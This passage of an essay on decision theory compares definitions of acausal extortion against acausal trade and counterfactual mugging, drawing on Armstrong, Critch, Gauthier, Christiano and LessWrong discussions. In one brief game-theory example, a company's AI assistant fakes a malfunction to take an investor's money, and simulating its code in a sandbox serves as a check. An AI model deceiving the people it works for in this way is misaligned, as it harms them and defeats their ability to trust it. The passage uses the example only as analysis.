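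In the simplest version, each of two agents can raise the other's utility by *x* at a cost to itself of *x*²/2. If both certainly exist and reason alike, each expects to gain *x* − *x*²/2, which is greatest at *x* = 1, where each gains half a unit. If each agent knows that it exists but gives the other only a probability *q* of existing, the expected return falls to *qx*, the best *x* falls to *q*, and each expects to gain *q*²/2. At *q* = ½ the gain is one eighth, a quarter of what it was. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because a partner is less likely to exist, and one that does exist has the same doubts and so gives less. He allows that an enormous number of potential partners might make up for the loss.

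A more radical proposal is for the agents to negotiate before any of them exists. LessWrong's post on decision algorithms describes "waiting souls" who agree on how much weight each set of values will get, regardless of which of them come to exist. There is no double decrease, but an agent may have to work for the values of someone who never existed. The post contrasts this with a bargain among agents that actually exist, in which nobody owes anything to a party that could not exist alongside them. Stricter agents join a trade only if they gain by it, and treat "no trade" as the default.

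Armstrong uses another Omega scenario to argue against the deal made before existence. Omega tells you that there was a 50 percent chance of your being born with radically different and stupid values, and the question is whether you owe those values anything. If Omega had simulated you and your alternative self beforehand, the simulations might have gained by striking a deal. But Armstrong argues that agreeing would not have benefited you at any point in your actual existence, and he compares the deal to insurance sold too late.

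The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Armstrong thinks an agent that considers the problem in time should turn itself into one that pays. But an agent that first thinks about the mugging when Omega announces tails has no profit motive for paying. Nesov's agent is in this position. An updateless agent would pay anyway, but Armstrong's argument gives other agents no reason to become updateless at that point.

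### Norms instead of bargains

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Andrew Critch expects most acausal dealings to work quite differently from a bargain between two parties. In the usual story, two civilizations simulate each other simulating each other, and so on. Critch thinks written arguments or proofs would take far fewer resources and avoid the regress. *Math for AI safety* describes simulating programs that also avoid it, by occasionally acting without simulating. Critch also thinks it is more efficient to work out what many distant civilizations would value or tolerate, since many of them could then reciprocate at once, and he compares this to moral philosophy.

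His formal model is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* mean "everyone keeps this norm", and suppose the parties keep the norm whenever they can prove the conditional "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". If they could prove *x*, they could also prove this conditional, so they would keep the norm. This shows that the conditional is true. The parties can prove it by the same reasoning, without first proving *x*, so they keep the norm.

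Critch's candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting consent before entering a home or filling another civilization's surroundings with copies of yourself. A community could also promote a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, which would help against extortion if the community had a norm against it. But Payor's lemma does not select good norms, because *x* could equally mean "everyone pays tribute". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation even for programs that can read each other's code. Critch argues for the boundary norms because he expects a wide range of civilizations to find them agreeable.

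### Assurances and threats

An agent that cannot inspect its partner may still be able to work out what a rational partner would do. David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they helped each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first will retire to Florida after the harvest, has no feelings about the neighbour, and cannot lie well enough to fake a promise. If rationality requires the best act at each moment, this farmer will not return the neighbour's help. The neighbour can foresee this, so both harvest alone.

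Gauthier thinks this shows that the account of rationality is wrong. He judges a way of deliberating by the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends, and a farmer who can sincerely promise to return help will receive it. His rule is to honour an assurance if and only if, when the time comes, you expect to be better off honouring it than if you had never given one. The comparison is with never having adopted the plan, not with never having been modelled. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, and later realize that the seller would have taken $50. Under this rule, you should still pay, because you prefer the purchase to no deal. But you may break a casual promise to meet someone if keeping it would wreck an important job interview.

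Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend at that moment to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier would drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. *On the Rationalist* objects that he has not ruled out "rational irrationality", in which it is rational to form the intention but irrational to act on it. Gauthier concedes that this position is consistent, but he prefers his own because a rational agent then has no need to outwit its own rationality.

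Gauthier's rule gives a different result for threats. Suppose two farms share a lane to the road, and the farmer at the far end stops helping to maintain it. The nearer farmer threatens to let the whole lane decay unless the other resumes helping, although maintaining it alone would be better than having no lane. The nearer farmer would have to carry out the threat only if it failed, and would then end up worse off than if there had been no threat. By Gauthier's rule, a rational person will not carry out such a threat, and one who knows this cannot sincerely make it.

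In the running trade example, an agent that gives after its partner has given ends up two units better off than it would have been without the arrangement, so it should keep its word. In the extortion case, suppose that carrying out the harm costs the threatener $50. If the target refuses, a threatener that follows through ends up $50 worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it should back down. This comparison separates a partner's promise from an extortioner's threat without defining extortion, but only if the harm costs the threatener something and the threatener is rational in Gauthier's sense.

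The rule is less helpful to a target whose threatener does not back down. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who becomes a "threat-ignorer" to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat and dying would be rational, but Parfit notes that he later revised his view. Under the 1994 rule, the victim should hand over the coconut, assuming that being killed is worse than never having become a threat-ignorer. The target in the running case should likewise pay once a credible demand has arrived, since refusing costs $1,000 and a target with no plan could have paid $100.

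Counterfactual mugging fails the test too. After tails, an agent that pays is $100 worse off than if it had never had a policy of paying, so by Gauthier's rule it should refuse. The toxin drinker, by contrast, has gained a million dollars from the plan. Gauthier saw the problem in a version of the harvest story. With no cooperation, one farmer gets 5. If the neighbour helps and the farmer returns the help, the farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4, so promising to help is a good bet. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise yields 0, which is worse than the 5 from making no promise. A promise to help only if lucky would not work either, because the neighbour would expect 8 from it and can get 9 by harvesting alone.

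The obvious repair is to honour any plan that was a good bet when you adopted it. Gauthier had defended this view earlier, and it would make the unlucky farmer keep the promise. It would also make an agent pay Omega if it were extended to plans the agent would have adopted had it known of the game. But the view also justifies carrying out threats. Suppose a threatener expects to be paid $100 four times in five, and to lose $50 carrying out the threat otherwise. Making the threat is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $50 = $70 on average, so by this standard the threatener should carry out the threats that fail. Gauthier came to reject the view because it requires someone to persist with a plan after learning that it has made things worse.

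Gauthier allows an agent to honour more promises and threats when they belong to a general policy. He then compares following the policy with never having adopted it, so gains in some cases can cover losses in others. An agent that faces many coin tosses can pay on tails, because one win of $10,000 covers a hundred losses of $100. If Nesov's Omega appears only once, paying passes the test only as part of a wider policy that has benefited the agent elsewhere. A threatener can reason the same way, because one successful demand for $100 covers the cost of punishing two targets who refuse. Gauthier accepts that a policy of making threats can be rational on these terms, at least towards people who are not fully rational.

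Gauthier still excludes what he calls "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could gain. The Mechanical Blackmail comes close, because the blackmailer would need a thousand payments of $1,000 to cover a single failure, which would cost her $1,000,000. But Gauthier's limit applies to someone who must still decide whether to carry out the threat, and the blackmailer has left that to a program she cannot stop.

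## Is the agent better off being expected to pay?

Gauthier's rule applies to the person who might have to carry out a threat. A simpler test is for the target to ask whether it would do better if others expected it to pay or to refuse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this test in a discussion under the post *Implicit extortion*. An agent is worse off if others expect it to pay extorters, but better off if they expect it to pay trading partners. Christiano thought this could serve as a definition, though there might be better ones and the boundary would be blurry.

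A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* had already given a plainer version in 2010. If you commit to accepting only very favourable terms, a trader will deal with someone else, which is bad for you, and a threatener will threaten someone else, which is good for you. Another commenter argued that paying blackmailers leads them to put more effort into digging up dirt on you or kidnapping your relatives, while paying traders leads them to put more effort into getting things you want.

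### The running cases

The table gives the agent's payoff depending on what the other party expects and what the agent then does. The mugging figures are averages over the coin toss.

| Case | Expected to refuse, and refuses | Expected to pay, and pays | Expected to pay, but refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | $0 | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Trade | 0 units | 2 units | 3 units |
| Extortion | $0 | −$100 | −$1,000 |

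The agent is better off being expected to pay in counterfactual mugging and acausal trade, but worse off in acausal extortion. This holds whether or not the expectation is accurate, so the test classifies all three cases correctly.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent is better off being expected to pay only if it evaluates the outcomes from before the coin toss. An agent that considers only its own branch would put the mugging in the same category as the extortion.

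An agent can apply Christiano's test without first knowing the right response, whereas Nesov's definition of blackmail requires that knowledge. Under Christiano's test, a demand can be extortion even when the right response is to pay. In the running case, this happens if the threatener misjudges 20 percent of targets, because being expected to pay still leaves the target worse off. An agent that has identified extortion therefore still has to work out whether to refuse.

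A situation is not extortion just because you wish it had never come about. A sceptic in the 2010 thread would rather get a free internet connection and $1,000 from the Flying Spaghetti Monster than pay for a connection. Another commenter answered that a reputation for refusing to pay would not bring this about. Such a reputation gives a threatener a reason to leave you alone, but it gives an internet provider no reason to connect you for free.

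Someone objected to Christiano that nobody ever pays without expecting to be better off for it, and asked how the test would sort three demands: $5 for a hamburger, $60 to keep a lock off your storage unit, and a daily tip to make sure that your latte is made with care. The hamburger is clearly a trade. The other two depend on facts that the objector left out. If the $60 is rent, the company would never have let the unit to someone it expected not to pay, so this is a trade too. If a stranger with a padlock wants the $60, he is there only because he expects to get it, and the demand is extortion. As for the latte, it matters how the barista treats customers who are known never to tip. If they get careless lattes, tippers are buying better service. If they get careful ones, and the barista skimps only on people who might give in, it is extortion. (The objector also compared paying a threatener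 to carrying an umbrella, but rain does not depend on how anyone would respond to it.)

The test is harder to use when nobody makes an explicit threat. Christiano's post is about threateners who harm the target whenever it doesn't do what they want, and let the target learn from experience. The target in the main example is a program trained by reinforcement learning, so it tries different actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. Every day someone asks it for $100 and launches a cyberattack if it doesn't pay. An attack costs the attacker $500 and the program $150. Over ten days, the program tries refusing once. The attacker collects $900, spends $500 on the attack and keeps $400.

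The program learns that paying costs $100 and refusing costs $150, so it keeps paying. It does not learn that an attacker who expected it always to refuse would have had no reason to spend $500 a day. The attacker can also disguise the extortion by first sending $20 for every $10 the program pays, then gradually replacing the rewards with punishments. Similarly, a company that faces a smear campaign each time it changes its product might conclude that its customers dislike change. A target has to realize that someone is acting on an expectation about it before it can apply Christiano's test.

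### Wishing to have been known to refuse

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed a similar definition. An offer from A to B is extortion if A knows that B would probably have done best if A had treated B's rejection as certain beforehand. In other words, A knows that B could rationally wish to have made a clear, public commitment to reject the offer.

The definition classifies the running cases correctly, again provided that the agent judges the mugging from before the coin toss. Other participants soon came up with cases where its classification seemed strange.

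In the first, a hostage-taker will kill a hostage unless he receives a million dollars and safe passage. A rescuer tells him that he will die if he kills the hostage and live if he lets the hostage go. The hostage-taker realizes too late that he should have hired a third party with a professional reputation for following the original instructions even if the client changes his mind. The rescuer's threat would then have been useless. The hostage-taker therefore wishes he had been known to reject the offer. The rescuer knows this, so he is an extortionist by the definition.

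One participant accepted this result and called it textbook extortion for a good cause. The person who had proposed the definition thought that people intuitively excuse the rescuer because the threat is a proportionate response to an earlier one. They would not excuse a rescuer who threatened to kill the hostage-taker's mother or his whole village. But it is hard to say when a threat stops being proportionate. The proposer also imagined someone threatening to punch a victim on the nose unless the victim hands over a dollar. The victim threatens the extorter's goldfish in return, and the threats escalate until the extorter threatens to destroy the universe and the victim hands over the dollar.

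Whether the definition should count the rescuer's threat as extortion depends on what the definition is for. If it is for deciding which threats to ignore, the verdict is correct, because the hostage-taker would gain from being known to ignore such threats. That doesn't mean the rescuer has done anything wrong. But an agent that used the definition to apply a rule against making extortionate offers could not threaten the hostage-taker, even to save the hostage.

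The second case involves two flatmates who care almost equally about having a clean home. One notices the dirt slightly sooner and so ends up doing all the chores. One day she announces that she will go on strike unless the other does half. He realizes that she would not have bothered with the ultimatum if he had committed earlier to never doing chores, so by the definition she is extorting him.

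The proposer was not sure about this, because a flatmate who expected refusal might not have gone on cleaning. She might have moved out, evicted him, or decided she preferred a messy home to an unfair one. Suppose a clean home is worth 10 to each of them and doing all the chores is a burden of 6. While she does all the cleaning, he gets 10 and she gets 4. If he agrees to share it, each gets 7. If she would have kept cleaning for a known refuser, her expectation that he would agree leaves him 3 worse off. If she would have moved out and left him to do all the cleaning, he would have got only 4, so the same expectation leaves him 3 better off. Under the definition, she is therefore an extortionist only if she would have put up with the old arrangement. This seems to be a fault, since the more patient she is, the more her request for a fair share looks like extortion.

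In the third case, a woman is walking down the street with a purse that a thief would like to take, but he is afraid that she would kick, scratch and call for help. She is in effect offering everyone she passes a deal in which she makes no trouble for them if they leave her purse alone. The thief wishes he had worn something frightening enough to convince her that resistance was pointless. She knows in a general way that a thief would wish this, and is relieved that nobody nearby looks that frightening. By the definition, she is constantly extorting good behaviour from everyone around her.

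This result is harder to accept than the one about the rescuer. She hasn't approached anyone or asked for anything, and an agent that refused everything the definition calls extortion would not be deterred from theft. A commenter in the 2010 thread had a similar worry about the law. People don't go to prison if everyone leaves them alone, so a rule of refusing blackmail seemed to mean ignoring the law as well. The only remedy the commenter could think of was a list of organizations whose threats one should obey, which seemed very ugly.

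The definition leaves out some forms of deterrence. If the woman would fight any thief, even with no hope of winning, the thief would have no reason to wish for the frightening clothes. Similarly, if a state imprisons thieves whether or not they can be deterred, nobody has a reason to want a reputation for being undeterrable. The definition covers only people who would drop their threats against someone sure to ignore them. That includes most sensible purse owners, who would not risk injury in a hopeless fight.

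The last case is a child who throws a tantrum on every shopping trip unless a parent buys a toy. If the parent had convincingly committed to buying no toys, the child would see that tantrums were futile and wouldn't throw them. Under the definition, the child is an extortionist, and the person who came up with the example agreed, so this verdict doesn't count against the definition. But the child and the purse owner are doing much the same thing, since both are ready to make trouble for someone who doesn't do what they want, and neither would bother if they knew it couldn't work.

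### Refusing the price or refusing to deal

Ordinary haggling causes a different problem. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $50. A buyer who is expected to pay $95 gains $5, while one known to refuse anything above $55 can gain $45. So a buyer who is quoted $95 wishes the seller had expected them to refuse it. If the seller knows this, the 2011 definition makes the seller an extortionist. The same reasoning would also make a buyer who offers $55 an extortionist.

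One solution is to compare accepting the terms with refusing all dealings with the other party, rather than with refusing only these terms. A buyer known never to buy anything gains nothing instead of $5, so even the sale at $95 is a trade. A target known never to deal with threateners also gains nothing, but avoids losing $100.

A commenter in the 2010 thread explained why hard bargaining has a limit in trade but not in blackmail. A buyer with no competitors might be able to hold out for 99 percent of the gains, which here would mean paying $50.50. But the buyer still wants the sale to happen, so they have to leave the seller something. If there are other buyers, demanding 99 percent is too much, because the seller will go to one of them. A target of blackmail doesn't want the deal to happen at all, so it can commit to a response that leaves the blackmailer with a loss. If this deters the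 blackmailer, the target is better off.

However, if the agent applies the question only to its dealings as a whole, a good bargain can hide a threat. Suppose the seller charges $60 for the item, which is worth $100 to the buyer, and then demands another $20 for not slashing the buyer's tyres. A buyer who pays both is still $20 better off than someone who never deals with this seller, so the whole package passes as a trade. Asking about the last $20 alone identifies the threat, because a buyer known to refuse it would have been $40 ahead. But by the same test, a seller who simply asks for $80 also counts as making a threat, if that seller would have taken $60 from a buyer known to pay no more.

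Some real pricing falls between the two. According to another commenter in the 2010 thread, nineteenth-century train companies fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that more people would buy second-class tickets. Passengers were presumably better off with the railway than without it. But if the companies had expected nobody to pay extra for comfort, they would have had no reason to make the benches so bad. The commenter wondered whether people's revulsion at such tactics is related to their dislike of blackmail.

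The incentives of the party making the demand may help to separate haggling from extortion. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* uses "brinksmanship" for threatening to wreck a deal unless you get the terms you want. If you have twenty potential partners and wreck a deal with one, the others will hear that you are difficult and offer you fewer and worse deals. But if you are extorting twenty people and one resists, carrying out the threat shows the other nineteen that you are serious, and they cannot avoid you by taking their business elsewhere.

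The distinction is less clear when one side has no other trading partner. Armstrong considers a dominant retailer that insists on cut-rate prices closer to an extortioner, because its refusal to buy would ruin a small supplier with no other customers. He also notes that a buyer who rejects every unfair deal acts much like a seller who practises brinksmanship, since both threaten to walk away unless they get the terms they want.

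Armstrong's extortioner is also a counterexample to Christiano's test. The extortioner might want one target to resist so that it can make an example of them, and a target known to refuse is the obvious choice. In the running case, such a target loses $1,000 if the extortioner expects refusal and $100 if it expects payment. The target is better off being expected to pay, so the demand counts as a trade under the test. The test gives the right answer again if the twenty targets apply it to themselves as a group. If the extortioner expected all twenty to refuse, it would have nobody left to frighten into paying, but no single target can create that expectation.

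Armstrong sets acausal cases aside, and distant parties have no audience in the usual sense. But a party that can predict an agent's policy of wrecking deals still has the same reason to look for another partner, even if it never sees a deal fail.

### An appeal to rights

The commenter who came up with the purse and tantrum examples suggested that they differ in rights. The child makes trouble to get something it has no right to, while the woman would make trouble to keep something that is hers. This distinction also covers the other cases: the hostage-taker has no right to kill, the lazy flatmate has no right to free cleaning, and the seller has a right to ask for $80 but not to slash anyone's tyres.

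Participants in the 2010 thread had similar ideas. One imagined a bystander who will save a drowning child only if you pay $1,000. This feels like blackmail even though the bystander threatens only to do nothing, and another commenter explained this by saying that people ought to save drowning children. On the same view, a wife who demands money for being faithful is extorting her husband, but if she wants a divorce and is free to get one, she may accept his money to stay faithful.

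Christiano's test gives a different result for the drowning child. If the bystander would have jumped in even for someone who was sure not to pay, being expected to pay costs you $1,000, and the demand is extortion. If the bystander would have walked away, being expected to pay saves the child, and the demand is a trade. So a callous bystander passes the test and a kinder one fails it. Under the appeal to rights, both bystanders are in the wrong, which is closer to what most people think of them, but that appeal doesn't show what you would gain by refusing.

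Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the definition of coercion should include morality. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, Robert Nozick held that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would be in the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. Other accounts use a moralized baseline, which compares the proposal with how the person making it ought to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists several, including one by Alan Wertheimer, who thought that more than one baseline can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

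A moral baseline is a problem even among people who agree about rights. *Are Markets Coercive?* criticizes libertarians for defining voluntary exchange as non-coercive, because calling something "coercion" then adds nothing to an argument. If a demand is extortion only when it violates someone's rights, you can't show that it violates their rights by pointing out that it is extortion. But leaving rights out has odd results. The legal theorist Robert Hale argued that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. As *Are Markets Coercive?* points out, the same reasoning implies that someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it.

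The larger problem with using rights to sort demands is that an agent dealing with distant strangers would first need a list of rights, and the other party might have a different list or none. Rights may also give no clear answer in acausal extortion, where the harm can fall on something in the threatener's own location. Suppose the target cares about a forest there, and the threatener will burn it down unless the target pays. If the threatener owns the forest, this looks like a landowner charging a neighbour to leave a tree standing, which many people would accept as a sale. Christiano's test can still separate extortion from a sale without establishing who owns the forest, but the target has to know whether the threatener would have burned it anyway.

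## Would the agent have been better off never being modelled?

Christiano's test compares two things that another party might expect of the agent. A related criterion compares the agent's outcome with what it would have been if the other party had never modelled it. Under this criterion, the agent should refuse any demand whose maker leaves it worse off than in that case. In the extortion case, a threatener that had never modelled the target would have made no demand, so a target that pays ends up $100 worse off. In the trade, a distant party that had never modelled the agent would have given it nothing, so an agent that gives ends up two units better off.

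Christiano's test wrongly counts the demand as a trade when Armstrong's extortioner picks a stubborn target to make an example of. The new comparison counts it as extortion, because the target would have lost nothing if the extortioner had never considered it. It also correctly counts ordinary haggling as trade, because a buyer who pays $95 for an item worth $100 is $5 better off than if the seller had never thought of them as a customer.

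Being modelled is not bad in itself. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, describe an investor with $100,000 who is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage it. If the company is honest, it and the investor gain $25,000 each. If it is dishonest, the assistant fakes a malfunction and the company takes everything. The investor expects this and leaves the money in the bank. Now suppose the investor can pay $7,000 to run the assistant's code in a sandbox and see what it would do. In one equilibrium, the investor runs the test five times in six and the company is honest 93 percent of the time. Compared with leaving the money in the bank, the investor gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

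In other games, the simulated player is worse off. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can even hurt both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

Sometimes only the simulator loses. In one game from Kovařík and colleagues, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. Left is better for the second player whatever the first does, so the first expects left and plays down, which gives the first player 2 and the second 1. But if the first player is certain to simulate the second, the second can play right, because the first player's best reply is then up. That gives the first player 1 and the second 2. A target that works out for itself what a distant threatener demands is in the first player's position. It may wish both that it had never modelled the threatener and that the threatener had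 never modelled it.

### Armstrong's default point

Armstrong makes a similar comparison in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, which draws extortion as a small game tree. The extorter moves first. It can leave things alone, which leads to the "default", or make a threat. After a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. With the running numbers, and a cost to the threatener of $50 for doing the harm, the outcomes are:

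| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Target surrenders | $100 | −$100 |
| Target resists and the threatener does the harm | −$50 | −$1,000 |
| Target resists and the threatener backs down | $0 | $0 |

Armstrong sets four conditions for extortion. First, the victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter. Second, surrender must be worse for the victim than the default. Third, carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default. Fourth, it must leave the victim worse off than the default. Armstrong uses the fourth condition to separate extortion from ordinary negotiation, in which both sides are always implicitly threatening to walk away. The running case meets all four. The third condition excludes threateners who would rather do the harm than not, although their targets also need a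 definition.

Whether an offer counts as extortion depends on what we take as the default. Suppose a seller says "$95 or nothing" for an item worth $100 to the buyer. If the default is no sale, a buyer who refuses is no worse off than the default, so the seller is haggling. But if the two had an understanding that the price would be $75, the default is a sale at that price, which leaves the buyer $25 ahead. Paying $95 is then $20 worse for the buyer than the default, and losing the sale is $25 worse, so the same offer is extortion.

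Most of Armstrong's examples involve people who disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. In another example, two people will die unless they trade food for water. If the default is that both die, any trade that saves them is a gain for both, however lopsided. But neither would ever want both to die, so they might instead take as their default a trade that keeps both alive. It would then be extortion for the one with water to threaten to withhold it unless the other gives more food.

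The never-modelled criterion turns some of these disputes into questions of fact. One of Armstrong's negotiators says that he has no quarrel with you, but may not be able to control his army when it arrives, and needs a concession from you. He is trying to pass off an attack as the default. Under the criterion, the attack is the default only if the army would have marched against a country that nobody expected to make concessions. The criterion is less useful for the Cuban missile crisis, since neither superpower could have avoided thinking about the other. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, Armstrong holds that extortion and brinksmanship are essentially the same when there is no clear default and neither side can leave the contest.

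Armstrong thinks having an agreed default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. A commenter on the post suggested using the outcome that negotiations would have reached anyway, which would save the effort of bargaining. For Cuba, that would be no missiles. Others replied that this outcome was far from obvious beforehand, given the missiles in Turkey. The proposed default would also still depend partly on threats, because who can threaten whom affects the likely outcome of negotiations. Distant parties who never communicate are even less likely to agree on a default, so they need one that each can work out alone.

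Asking about modelling distinguishes extortion from trade fairly well in another of Armstrong's examples, in which a photographer sells pictures of an adulterous couple back to them. If he followed them because he expected them to pay, this is extortion, since they would have been better off if he had never thought about what they would do. If they wandered into a picture that he was going to publish anyway, paying him to suppress it is a trade.

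But suppose that photographers never plan this, and those who work away from popular meeting places can't make a living and change jobs. The photographer has not modelled the couple, but he is there only because couples like them pay. To count this as extortion, the criterion has to cover the process that kept him in business as well as his own thoughts.

### Regretting the encounter

A commenter on the same post proposed asking whether you would regret having met the other party. You would regret meeting someone who put you in a bad situation and then charged you to get out of it, but not a trader who sold you something you badly needed. An insurer may frighten you with descriptions of house fires, but a protection racket has to burn some houses down, or at least be able to. Another commenter found the contrast less clear, because the Mafia did provide some benefits, and governments that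 run emergency services lock up people who refuse to pay for them.

This version can disagree with the never-modelled criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Nozick's case of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. An owner who had never considered how the slave might respond would have carried on with the beatings, so the proposal passes the never-modelled criterion. The slave would still be far better off never having met the owner. Nozick also classed the proposal as a threat, but for a different reason. When the predictable and morally expected courses of events differ, he used as the baseline whichever one the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten.

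David Zimmerman's baseline is closer to the regret version. He imagines a destitute islander who accepts work for a pittance because it is better than no work. But if the employer has been stopping the islanders from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what they could have had without that interference, and calls the offer coercive.

The regret version and Zimmerman's baseline give a better account of who has wronged whom, but they are less useful for deciding whether to refuse. Refusing would not give the slave a life without the owner. If the owner would beat even a slave who was sure to refuse, refusing only means another beating. The same applies to a distant party that has always burned forests for its own reasons and offers to spare one for $100. A target that cares about the forest has good reason to regret that this party exists, but a policy of refusing would not save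 the forest.

### Before or after the coin toss

Regret also depends on when the agent looks back. Suppose a homeowner has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire that would cost $200,000, and insures against it for $300 a year. At the start of the year, the insurance replaces an expected loss of $400 with a certain loss of $300. If there has been no fire by the end of the year, the homeowner is $300 worse off than if the insurer had never existed, but few people would call the insurance extortion.

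Counterfactual mugging works in the same way. The table compares an agent that pays with one that nobody has modelled, assuming perfect forecasts.

| Case | Never modelled | Pays, judged only where it pays | Pays, judged across all branches and locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | $0 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Trade | 0 units | −1 unit | 2 units |
| Extortion | $0 | −$100 | −$100 |

Counterfactual mugging and acausal trade both change from a loss to a gain once the agent counts what happens outside its own branch or location. Acausal extortion remains a loss, because being modelled by the threatener does not benefit the payer in any branch.

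So an agent gets all three of the usual answers from the criterion, as from Christiano's test, only if it already judges from before the toss, and the criterion gives it no reason to do so. Gauthier's rule similarly compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. Because he makes the comparison after the result is known, an agent following his rule would refuse Omega.

Judging from an even earlier point can produce the wrong answer for extortion. Suppose an agent knows so little about its situation that it is equally likely to turn out to be the threatener or the target. If targets pay, it gains $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time. Its average gain is zero, which is no worse than if nobody had modelled anybody, so the extortion passes the test. The agent therefore has to judge from a point where it doesn't know how the coin landed but does know which party it is.

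### If the other party expected no response

A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested defining the default as what the other party would do if it did not think you could respond to incentives. For the bystander who asks for $1,000 to rescue a drowning child, this gives the same result as Christiano's test. The demand would be blackmail if it came from Larks, another participant, who would presumably just save the child, but trade if it came from Clippy, an imaginary AI on LessWrong that cares only about making paperclips.

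The regret version treats the two alike. If Larks had not been at the pond, the child would have drowned, so you are glad Larks was there even if it cost you $1,000.

Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline", as described in the ethics handout *Coercion*, compares a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. At first, this gives the same result. But Frankfurt makes an exception when the proposer has you in their power. Refusing to help can then be a threat if you can't readily get help elsewhere, you would be much worse off without it, and the price is unfair or improper. If $1,000 is an unfair price for an easy rescue, both Larks and Clippy are making threats. This seems right as a moral judgement, but an agent that refused Clippy on these grounds would leave the child to drown, and someone still has to decide what a fair price would be.

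The 2010 proposal has a more basic problem. Another commenter objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a well-defined agent, and asked what it would respond to instead, such as a random number generator or subliminal messages. Nesov pointed out that such an agent might give away the $1,000 by default.

In the running extortion case, the verdict depends on which target the payer is compared with. A threatener would leave alone a target that refused whatever the incentives, so the payer is $100 worse off than that target. But a target that paid whatever the incentives would also lose $100, so the payer is no worse off than that target and the demand passes the test.

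One way to repair the proposal is to suppose that the other party sees a rock where the agent is, and so has no reason to threaten it or offer it a trade. This makes the comparison close to one with a target known always to refuse. It is better in one respect, because an extortioner might punish a stubborn target to frighten others but would have no such reason to punish a rock.

### Why a default that did not happen should count

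All these versions are open to Nesov's objection that the default is no longer available once a demand has arrived. In the comments, he asked readers to assume, as part of the problem, that the other party could not have stayed silent, even though the agent can't prove this. Since a false statement implies anything, a defender of these versions would then have to explain why supposing that the blackmailer never got in touch doesn't also imply that the Moon is made of cheese.

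A commenter answered that one should imagine the smallest change that would make the difference. One could simulate the universe up to the moment before the contact, then tap the blackmailer's brain so that they decide against it, and the Moon would still be made of the same stuff. Nesov agreed that people reason this way but did not think it explained why the agent should care about a world it is not in.

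He also asked whether an agent that imagines itself acting differently should imagine other people's thoughts about it changing too. The commenter said it should, to the extent that the agent's own characteristics caused those thoughts. This is crucial when the other party is a predictor, because refusing a demand looks like a pure loss if the agent changes its imagined behaviour but leaves the prediction the same.

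Elsewhere in the thread, Nesov agreed with a commenter that blackmail and trade differ in what you want the other party to do. He added that an agent's decision procedure should not treat the default, "no offer", as irrelevant merely because the agent's observations have ruled it out. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, with the other player in place of the coin. The default still matters after an offer, just as heads still matters after the coin lands tails, because the agent's policy affects what happens in the unobserved case or how likely that case is.

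If this is why the default counts, it should count only as far as the agent's policy can bring it about. The never-modelled criterion ignores that limit. Paying is the better policy against the threatener that misjudges 20 percent of targets, but a payer is still $80 worse off on average than if the threatener had never modelled it. A target that follows the criterion therefore refuses, and loses $120 more on average than a payer, because the criterion compares paying with an outcome of $0 that neither policy can secure.

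The criterion does better with a threatener that makes no forecasts and sends the same demand to everyone. Such a threatener has not modelled the target, so under the criterion the target may pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. That is the right policy if the demand would have come regardless. Armstrong's tree and the regret version still classify the demand as extortion, and fairly so, but a target that refused for that reason would lose $900 more than if it had paid, and would deter nobody. As with the photographers, the answer may change if the threatener makes demands only because targets in general pay.

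### A gift followed by a threat

Suppose a party gives the agent $500, then demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 of harm if the agent refuses. An agent that pays ends up $400 ahead, while one that refuses ends up $500 behind. The agent that pays is better off than if it had never met this party, yet the demand for $100 still looks like extortion.

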